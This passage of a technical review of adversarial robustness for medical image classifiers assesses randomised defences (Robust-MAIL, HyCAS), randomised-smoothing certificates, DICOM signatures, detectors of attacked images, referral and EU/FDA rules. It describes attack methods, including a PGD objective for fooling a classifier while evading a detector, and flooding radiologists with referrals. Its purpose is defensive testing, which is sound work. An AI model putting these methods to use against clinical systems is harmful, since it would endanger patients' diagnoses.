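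| Images | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 86.66% | 87.70% |
| Skin | 72.49% | 66.85% |
| Retina | 90.17% | 87.83% |

On chest X-rays, accuracy is higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, which is a warning sign. The one-point gap could come from the random draws, or AutoAttack may have run with fewer steps, used a smaller budget or followed the gradient of a single draw. The abstract doesn't give the budgets, the clean accuracies or the number of draws per gradient. All three are worth checking before relying on the 87.70%.

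*Effective and Robust Multimodal Medical Image Analysis* (Dhar, Zaidi and Haghighat, 2026) reports the CT results. Its defence, Robust-MAIL, multiplies the input to each attention sigmoid by random noise, and the network learns the noise strength for each channel. An input of 2.2 normally gives a sigmoid output, or gate, of 0.90. Noise that halves the input lowers the gate to 0.75, and noise that raises the input by half increases the gate to 0.96. Robust-MAIL also replaces some convolutional filters with random numbers. A related framework adds a generative network that tries to clean the image first, which gives an attacker one more component to include in the gradient calculation.

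Robust-MAIL identified organs on abdominal CT slices with 44.2% accuracy under PGD at 4/255 and 55.6% under AutoAttack. CAP, added to the same underlying network for comparison, scored 40.7% and 51.9%. AutoAttack looks weaker than PGD here because Dhar and colleagues generated the attacked images on a different network, a ResNet-101. This makes it a transfer attack, so the 55.6% can't be compared with ordinary AutoAttack results.

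The PGD result is also likely too high. The attack used one set of random numbers to compute each perturbation, and the network then drew a new set before classifying the altered image. An attacker who averaged over draws could overcome at least part of the robustness that Dhar and colleagues attribute to this change. The attack's step size was also 10/255, larger than the entire 8/255 range permitted for each pixel. One step could carry a pixel from one limit past the other, so PGD couldn't make fine adjustments.

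Even so, 44.2% is not impressive. Mouton and colleagues' network, which had no random parts, scored 67.9% under white-box AutoAttack at the same budget on a related set of CT organ slices. The comparison is only rough because their images were much smaller and they used balanced accuracy.

Robust-MAIL's noise experiments also lack an important control. On skin images, the network's accuracy under PGD attack was 0% without any random parts, 60.7% with random filters alone, and 65.6% with attention noise as well. The 0% suggests that the network without random parts had no adversarial training, since adversarially trained networks usually keep some accuracy. If so, the rise to 60.7% combines the effects of adversarial training and randomness. Attention noise added 4.9 points, and 8.2 points in a similar test on tuberculosis X-rays, but these gains were measured only against an attack that didn't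 average over the noise.

### What a certified radius guarantees

However many attacks fail, a stronger one may succeed. Randomised smoothing uses noise differently, to prove that no change below a certain size can alter the classifier's answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f and build a smoothed classifier g:

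g(x) = the class that f gives most often to x + noise

The noise is independent at each pixel, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. In practice, software classifies many noisy copies of the image and counts the votes. If the winning class has a probability of at least p_A and every other class has at most p_B, the certified radius is

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. No perturbation with an L2 size below R can change the winning class. With two classes, the formula becomes R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 0.25 and the winning class has a probability of 99%, R is 0.58.

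The proof rests on how far the noisy copies move. When an attacker shifts the image, all the copies shift by the same amount, but the new cloud of copies still overlaps heavily with the old one. Cohen and colleagues work out which classifier would lose the most votes from such a shift. It is one with a flat boundary at right angles to the attack, and its winning share falls to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

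In the example, an attack of size 0.3 could cut the winner's share from 99% to 87% at worst. This worst-case share falls to 50% when the attack size equals the certified radius. The proof makes no assumption about f, so it covers networks with attention modules, saturated gates or random parts, and the guarantee holds whether or not an attacker can find good gradients.

The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to f on a single image. It ensures that the answer won't change, but the answer may still be wrong. Papers therefore report certified accuracy at a radius r, which is the share of test images that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. On ImageNet photographs, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, with 67% accuracy on clean images. Each certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, often set at 0.1%, because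 the software estimates probabilities from a sample of votes.

These radii are small on CT. An L2 radius of 1.0 on a 224 × 224 slice covers a change of 1/224 at every pixel, or 6.7 HU in the lung window. An L∞ attack at 4/255 can change every pixel by 23.5 HU, well outside the radius. If the network receives three copies of the slice, each with its own noise, the covered change shrinks to 3.9 HU.

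At σ = 0.25, the noise is large, with a standard deviation of 375 HU at each pixel in the lung window. The classifier must recognise disease through that much noise, or the votes will be too close to certify anything useful. The noise should obscure large lesions much less than small or faint ones, because a network can average it over more pixels.

### Certificates with attention noise

In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) combine attention noise with certificates in a network called HyCAS. They tested it on eight image datasets, including photographs, chest X-rays, skin images and retinal images, but no CT. Each HyCAS block sends its input through three parallel streams. One removes fine detail, one uses convolutions scaled so they can't amplify a change, and one uses random filters. The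 block then applies attention noise, which multiplies the features by random numbers between 0 and 1, and adds the result to the original features.

On chest X-rays, HyCAS had a certified accuracy of 41.4% at a radius of 1.0, compared with 34.1% for adaptive smoothing, the best competing method, and 22.8% for plain smoothing. An experiment on CIFAR-10 suggests that this advantage came mainly from components other than attention noise. Adding all of HyCAS's components to plain smoothing raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.75 from 32.4% to 44.3%. Attention noise, added last, accounted for 2.0 of those 11.9 points.

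Some of the results for plain smoothing can't be right under the stated settings. With 100,000 votes and a 0.1% chance of error, even a unanimous vote gives a lower bound of only 0.99993 on p_A, so the largest radius that can be certified at σ = 0.25 is 0.95. Yet the comparison reports certified accuracies for plain smoothing of 15.7% on chest X-rays and 10.5% on skin images at a radius of 1.0, where both should be zero.

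HyCAS has a second kind of certificate, based on the gap between the two highest class scores. If a perturbation of size d can move any score by at most 2d, it can close a gap Δ only when 4d is at least Δ, so the certified radius is Δ/4. A gap of 2 would give a radius of 0.5. The 2d limit is difficult to prove. Multiplying features by numbers from 0 to 1 and adding the original features can at most double a change, but this is guaranteed only if those numbers don't depend on the image.

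The proof assumes that the gates don't depend on the image. According to the paper's appendix, however, HyCAS computes them by adding noise to attention maps, which it computes from the image's features. An attacker could then change the gates as well as the features, which is the weakness of attention modules described earlier, and a block could more than double a change to its input. Stacking blocks compounds this, and even 16 blocks that each doubled a change would multiply it by 65,536. HyCAS compensates by shrinking the final scores, but this shrinks the gap between them by the same factor.

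For each image, the published algorithm reports the larger of the two certificates. However, one certificate covers a classifier that takes a vote over noisy images, and the other covers a classifier that compares scores without adding noise to the image, so a guarantee for one classifier does not apply to the other. The smoothing certificate is safer because Cohen and colleagues' proof holds whatever happens inside the attention layers.

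HyCAS's results against actual attacks have the same weakness as Robust-MAIL's. On chest X-rays, its accuracy was 89.5% on clean images and 86.9% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Dhar and colleagues held the random numbers fixed while computing each attack and drew new ones for the test. They argue that fixed noise gives the attack well-defined gradients, so the robustness doesn't come from gradient masking. But those gradients were computed with different noise from that used in the test. Dhar and colleagues also note that attacks that average over the noise have often defeated earlier randomised defences.

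HyCAS and two other randomised defences tested alongside it beat ordinary adversarial training by 8 to 13 points under AutoAttack on the chest X-rays. This could be because they are more robust, or because the attack handles randomness badly.

The HyCAS results may also contain a reporting error. On four medical image datasets at two perturbation budgets, its accuracies and standard deviations are exactly the same under PGD as under APGD, AutoAttack's improved version of PGD. Ordinary adversarial training scored lower under APGD in all eight cases.

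HyCAS is slow. The HyCAS version of a ResNet-50 took 68.3 milliseconds to classify an image, compared with 4.6 for the ordinary network. At that speed, certifying one slice with 100,100 passes would take 1.9 hours, compared with about eight minutes for plain smoothing on the ordinary network. Processing many noisy copies at once would shorten both times. A team that wants certificates for CT classifiers should therefore try plain smoothing first and add attention noise only if it increases the certified accuracy on validation patients.

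## Protecting a classifier in clinical use

Adversarial training does not make a classifier safe to use without other safeguards. Mouton and colleagues' organ classifier, the most rigorously tested of the CT networks, still misclassified about a third of its tiny slices under AutoAttack. A hospital can also check that nobody has altered the file, look for traces of an attack in the image, and send doubtful cases to a radiologist.

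### Proving that nobody has altered the file

A digital signature protects a scan against changes of any size. The signing device computes a fingerprint of the file, a short number that changes if any pixel changes, and signs it with a secret key. The receiving software recomputes the fingerprint and checks it against the signature with the matching public key. A 1 HU change and a forged tumour both fail this check, so the developer does not have to choose a perturbation budget.

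DICOM has supported digital signatures since 2001, according to *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* (Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer, 2020). A signature can cover all or part of an image and is stored in the file's header. For a CT classifier, it should cover the pixels, the patient's identity and the two numbers that convert stored values to HU. Otherwise an attacker could change the HU values throughout the scan by editing one of those numbers, without altering the stored pixels.

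An attacker who alters a scan but can't forge a new signature may delete the original one. If the hospital also accepts unsigned scans, the altered file will look like one of them. The classifier should therefore reject unsigned files from any scanner that is supposed to sign its scans.

But most scanners can't sign images. Eichelberg and colleagues describe a workaround in which a very small computer receives the images from one scanner, signs them and forwards them to the archive. A scan altered before it reaches this computer still gets a valid signature. In the drug trial imagined earlier, signing the files when the hospital uploads them would be useless, because the attacker works at the hospital and alters the files before upload. The signature has to come from the scanner or from a device that the hospital's staff can't control.

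Signatures also expire, typically after a few years, because computers get faster and old algorithms become easier to break. This hardly affects a classifier that reads a scan within minutes. An auditor who checks a drug trial five years later would need a certified timestamp from an outside service, confirming that the fingerprint existed on a given date.

Software that handles a scan on its way to the classifier can invalidate the scan's signature without any attack, for instance by storing a number in a different format. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2026c* (2026), the security part of the DICOM standard, has a profile that requires systems to remove signatures that may have become invalid and add new ones covering the data they were able to verify. The hospital then has to trust every system that re-signed the file, so it should keep that chain short and check the signature before windowing or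 resizing the scan.

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that also protects web traffic, encrypts a scan as it travels between two machines, which stops anyone on the network from reading or changing it. If the hospital's encryption had worked, it would have defeated the device that Mirsky and colleagues hid between a scanner and the archive. TLS does not stop an intruder from altering a file on either machine.

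The standard allows both signatures and encryption, but Eichelberg and colleagues found in 2020 that they were uncommon inside hospital networks. Buyers had little reason to ask for these features while most of their other devices lacked them, so manufacturers had little reason to add them. No accepted standard existed either for issuing and renewing the certificates that an image archive would need.

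A more recent scan, run by Trend Micro in November and December 2025, also found little encryption. Of the 3,627 DICOM servers it found exposed online, five used the port reserved for encrypted transfer. More of them may use encryption, because TLS can run on other ports. Servers left open to the internet are also probably worse protected than average. For hospitals that want to improve their security, a practice guide from NIST, the US standards agency, describes an example of a protected image archive built from commercial products.

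A watermark hidden in the pixels is a poor choice for a scan that a neural network will analyse, although some researchers prefer it to a signature because it is harder to remove. The watermark is a faint pattern spread over the image, and Eichelberg and colleagues warn that a network trained on a mixture of marked and unmarked scans could learn to recognise the mark instead of the disease.

### Detecting altered images

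Where signatures are missing, a second network can look for traces of an attack before the classifier gives an answer. Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, tested five such detectors on the 2,600 lung nodules from the group's earlier work on adversarial training. Two were complete networks. The other three applied simpler statistical methods to features that a DenseNet had extracted. All five trained on clean nodules and on nodules attacked with the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps. The table shows how often they sorted clean and attacked nodules correctly at ε = 0.004:

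| Detector | FGSM | PGD | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.0% | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| Logistic regression | 95.1% | 94.1% | 87.6% |
| Support vector machine | 93.5% | 92.6% | 86.9% |
| Random forest | 93.9% | 90.6% | 81.2% |

The two complete networks did very well, though the ResNet detector that was perfect on CT under PGD scored only 90.0% on brain MRI. Detection was easier in these tests than it would be in a hospital, because half of the test images were attacked. If a detector wrongly flags 0.3% of clean scans and attackers alter one scan in 10,000, it will raise about 30 false alarms for every real attack. If it checks 300 slices per patient with the same error rate for each slice, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one slice in 59% of clean scans. Even the perfect score on CT came from only about 870 clean nodules, which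 is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 0.35%.

The attack could change scan values by fractions of an HU, which a stored file usually can't hold, so the detectors may also have relied on traces that a real attack wouldn't leave. A fairer test would save the attacked scans as DICOM files, reload them and then run the detectors on them.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that Joel and colleagues aimed every attack at the classifier and none at the detector. A detector is another neural network, so an attacker who has it can compute its gradients too. Instead of maximising only the classifier's loss, the attacker can use PGD to maximise

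L(θ, x′, y) − λ · s(x′)

where s(x′) is the detector's score for "attacked" and λ sets how much the attacker cares about staying hidden. Suppose that brightening one pixel raises the classifier's loss at a rate of 0.3 but raises the detector's score at a rate of 0.5. With λ = 1, the combined slope is −0.2, so the attacker darkens the pixel instead. That pixel now works slightly against the attack on the classifier, but the image has thousands of others. A developer should run this attack with several values of λ and count it as successful whenever the classifier is wrong and the detector stays silent.

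An attacker can also make smaller changes. Joel and colleagues found that their detectors missed very small perturbations, but pointed out that these do less harm to the classifier. Although this is true on average, an attacker needs to change only the scans that matter, and the classifier's prediction flips very easily for some scans.

The same study reports that detection and adversarial training were about equally effective on CT. On a test set of half clean and half attacked images, the undefended classifier scored 50.6%, compared with 75.6% with detection and 75.8% with adversarial training. The last two scores are not directly comparable, because the detection score leaves out the attacked images that the detector correctly flagged, while the adversarially trained classifier had to diagnose them. The detection score is therefore almost the same as the original classifier's accuracy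 on clean images. Detection makes sense only if someone is available to handle the flagged scans.

Whoever checks a flagged scan shouldn't try to confirm an attack by looking at the picture, since the changes are usually invisible. It is better to fetch the scan again from the scanner and compare the two files. A radiologist can still diagnose from the flagged scan after a gradient attack, but not if someone has forged or erased a tumour.

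### Sending doubtful cases to a radiologist

Scans whose classification is easiest to flip with an attack are also the ones a classifier most often gets wrong without one. In their 2021 study, Joel and colleagues used PGD to find how large a change was needed to flip the classifier's answer for each test image. When they removed the 20% of images that flipped most easily, accuracy on the remaining CT nodules rose from 75.4% to 81.3%.

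This means the classifier was right on only about 52% of the removed nodules, hardly better than guessing between two classes. These nodules made up a fifth of the images but about 39% of its mistakes. A hospital could send such cases to a radiologist and let the software classify the rest, although it would still get nearly one in five of those wrong. Before adopting this method, a developer should compare it with the simpler one of referring the scans whose predicted probability is closest to 50%.

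The study removed unattacked images, but the same search could also expose attacks. If an attacker changes a correct answer by altering pixels by at most ε, the original scan is within ε of the altered one, and the classifier gives it a different answer. A search of every image within ε of the altered scan would therefore always find a change of answer, and the software could refer the case.

PGD can't search every image, and an attacker who knows about the search can look for altered scans for which PGD doesn't find a change that restores the original answer. Even with this limitation, the argument is a reason to combine referral with adversarial training. With an undefended classifier, a search at 4/255 changes the answer for nearly every scan, so the software would refer almost everything. With Mouton and colleagues' hardened organ classifier, AutoAttack at that budget lowered accuracy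 by 5.8 points. The software would refer between 6% and 32% of clean slices, depending on how many of the wrong answers could also be flipped.

Referral could also let an attacker who can't change a diagnosis overwhelm the radiologists by altering hundreds of scans just enough to trigger referrals. The hospital should set an alarm for sudden rises in the referral rate.

### When does hardening pay?

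A hospital still has to decide whether a hardened classifier is worth its lower accuracy on ordinary scans. Here is an example with 1,000 chest scans, of which 100 show a suspicious nodule. All the figures are assumptions:

| Assumed performance | Ordinary classifier | Hardened classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, unaltered scans | 90% | 86% |
| Specificity, unaltered scans | 90% | 88% |
| Sensitivity, attacked scans | 0% | 65% |
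| Specificity, attacked scans | 0% | 70% |

With no attacks, the ordinary classifier misses 10 nodules and raises 90 false alarms, a total of 100 errors. The hardened one misses 14 and raises 108 false alarms, a total of 122. Hardening therefore costs 22 extra errors per 1,000 scans. If attackers pick scans at random, each attack adds an average of 0.9 errors to the ordinary classifier's total but only 0.183 to the hardened one's. The break-even point is

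22 / (0.9 − 0.183) ≈ 31 attacked scans per 1,000

| Attacked scans per 1,000 | Errors, ordinary | Errors, hardened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 122 |
| 10 | 109 | 124 |
| 31 | 128 | 128 |
| 100 | 190 | 140 |

This treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose instead that missing a nodule is as bad as ten false alarms. The break-even point then depends heavily on what the attackers want:

| Scans that attackers alter | Break-even, all errors equal | Break-even, a miss counts as ten false alarms |
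|---|---|---|
| Any scan | 31 per 1,000 | 43 per 1,000 |
| Only scans with a nodule | 32 per 1,000 | 8 per 1,000 |
| Only scans without a nodule | 31 per 1,000 | 81 per 1,000 |

Even 8 per 1,000 is a high rate for a hospital that reads its own scans, since nobody has documented such an attack in clinical use. If signature checks stop nine out of ten altered files, attackers would have to tamper with about 310 of every 1,000 scans to reach the first break-even point.

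Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on clean images by more or less than in this example. Joel and colleagues (2023) ran the adversarially trained classifier on the images left after detection, nearly all of them clean, so their results allow a rough estimate of the loss. On CT it scored 77.6%, compared with 75.6% for the ordinary classifier, so there was no visible loss at that tiny perturbation budget. On mammograms it scored 70.4%, compared with 76.4%. With those figures, the adversarially trained mammogram classifier would make fewer errors than the ordinary one only if attackers altered more than about 13% of images.

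A developer who finds the loss of accuracy on unaltered scans too large can first try a smaller perturbation budget in training or a lower β in TRADES. The developer can also keep the ordinary classifier for diagnosis, run the hardened one beside it, and send the scan to a radiologist when they disagree. In the example, the two would disagree on between 22 and 222 unaltered scans per 1,000, depending on how many errors they share. An attacker would have to fool both classifiers, and the hardened one would still be right on 65% to 70% of attacked scans, which would expose the attack. If the radiologist reads the referred scans correctly, this arrangement makes no more errors on unaltered scans than the ordinary classifier does alone.

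The third choice is to leave the classifier undefended and spend the money on signatures, access control and radiologists' time. This is probably the best choice for a hospital department that uses the software only as a second reader. Joel and colleagues concluded that neither detection nor adversarial training gives full protection, and that clinicians should closely supervise this kind of software.

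### What regulators require

In the United States, makers of networked medical devices must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security flaws and a list of the device's software components. The FDA's June 2025 revision of its device cybersecurity guidance also recommends submitting a threat model and the results of security testing. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists model evasion, the security term for adversarial examples, among the threats to consider. Neither document sets a minimum robust accuracy. Guidance isn't binding and the FDA revises it often, so developers should check for newer versions before applying.

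The European Union's AI Act is more explicit, and it treats AI medical devices that require outside assessment as high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of high-risk systems must achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, state the accuracy in the instructions for use, and take measures against attacks, including adversarial examples. But Article 15 doesn't specify a perturbation norm, a perturbation budget or a test. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in these provisions and hope to inform the standards that will add the missing detail.

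Those standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published so far, on quality management. Partly for this reason, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties, which now apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028. A classifier on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which could affect public hospitals. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must also specify where existing device law is strict enough to replace parts of the AI Act.

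These dates could change again, because the EU is also revising its medical device law. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the European Parliament will vote on the revision in December 2026. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing and certification companies, warns that the revision could take medical devices out of the AI Act. The association has a stake in the outcome, because its members would lose work, but a developer planning for 2028 should still follow the vote.

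### What to record and when to retest

Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* lists documents that help show compliance, including records of the system's accuracy, error rates and limits, and reports of robustness tests under difficult conditions. For a CT classifier, the robustness report should contain the threat model, the budget in HU, the window and pixel scale, the attack settings, and sensitivity and specificity under attack. The developer should also keep the exact model, preprocessing code and attack code so others can repeat the test.

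The hospital also needs a record for each scan. This should include the file's fingerprint at the scanner and at the classifier, the result of the signature check, the model and software versions, the classifier's score, any alarm or referral, and the radiologist's final reading. If the two fingerprints differ, the file changed between the scanner and the classifier. Without the scanner fingerprint, a hospital that suspects an attack months later may be unable to confirm it.

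A robustness result applies only to the system that the developer tested. These changes call for a new test:

| Change | What can go wrong | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New scanner, dose or reconstruction method | Noise and texture differ from the training scans | Accuracy on local scans, noise in HU, false alarms and referral rate |
| New window or pixel scale | The same ε means a different change in HU | Clean accuracy and all attacks, with the budget recalculated |
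| Retrained or fine-tuned model | Fragile patterns may return | Everything, including attacks designed for the defence |
| New detector or referral threshold | Attackers may have an easier way past it | The joint attack on classifier and detector |
| New preprocessing software | Rounding or resizing may hide gradients | PGD, AutoAttack and a transfer attack |

A change of window is the easiest to overlook. If a hospital switches from the lung window to one 400 HU wide and the developer retrains with the same perturbation budget of 4/255, the new model is trained against changes of only up to 6.3 HU instead of 23.5 HU. To cover the original range, the developer would have to raise the budget to about 15/255, which may be too large for the network to learn from.

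Retraining can also raise legal questions. In the EU, a significant design change after August 2028 ends the exemption for older devices. In the US, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve planned updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes and how the manufacturer will test them. Those tests should include measuring robust accuracy at the threat model's attack budget.
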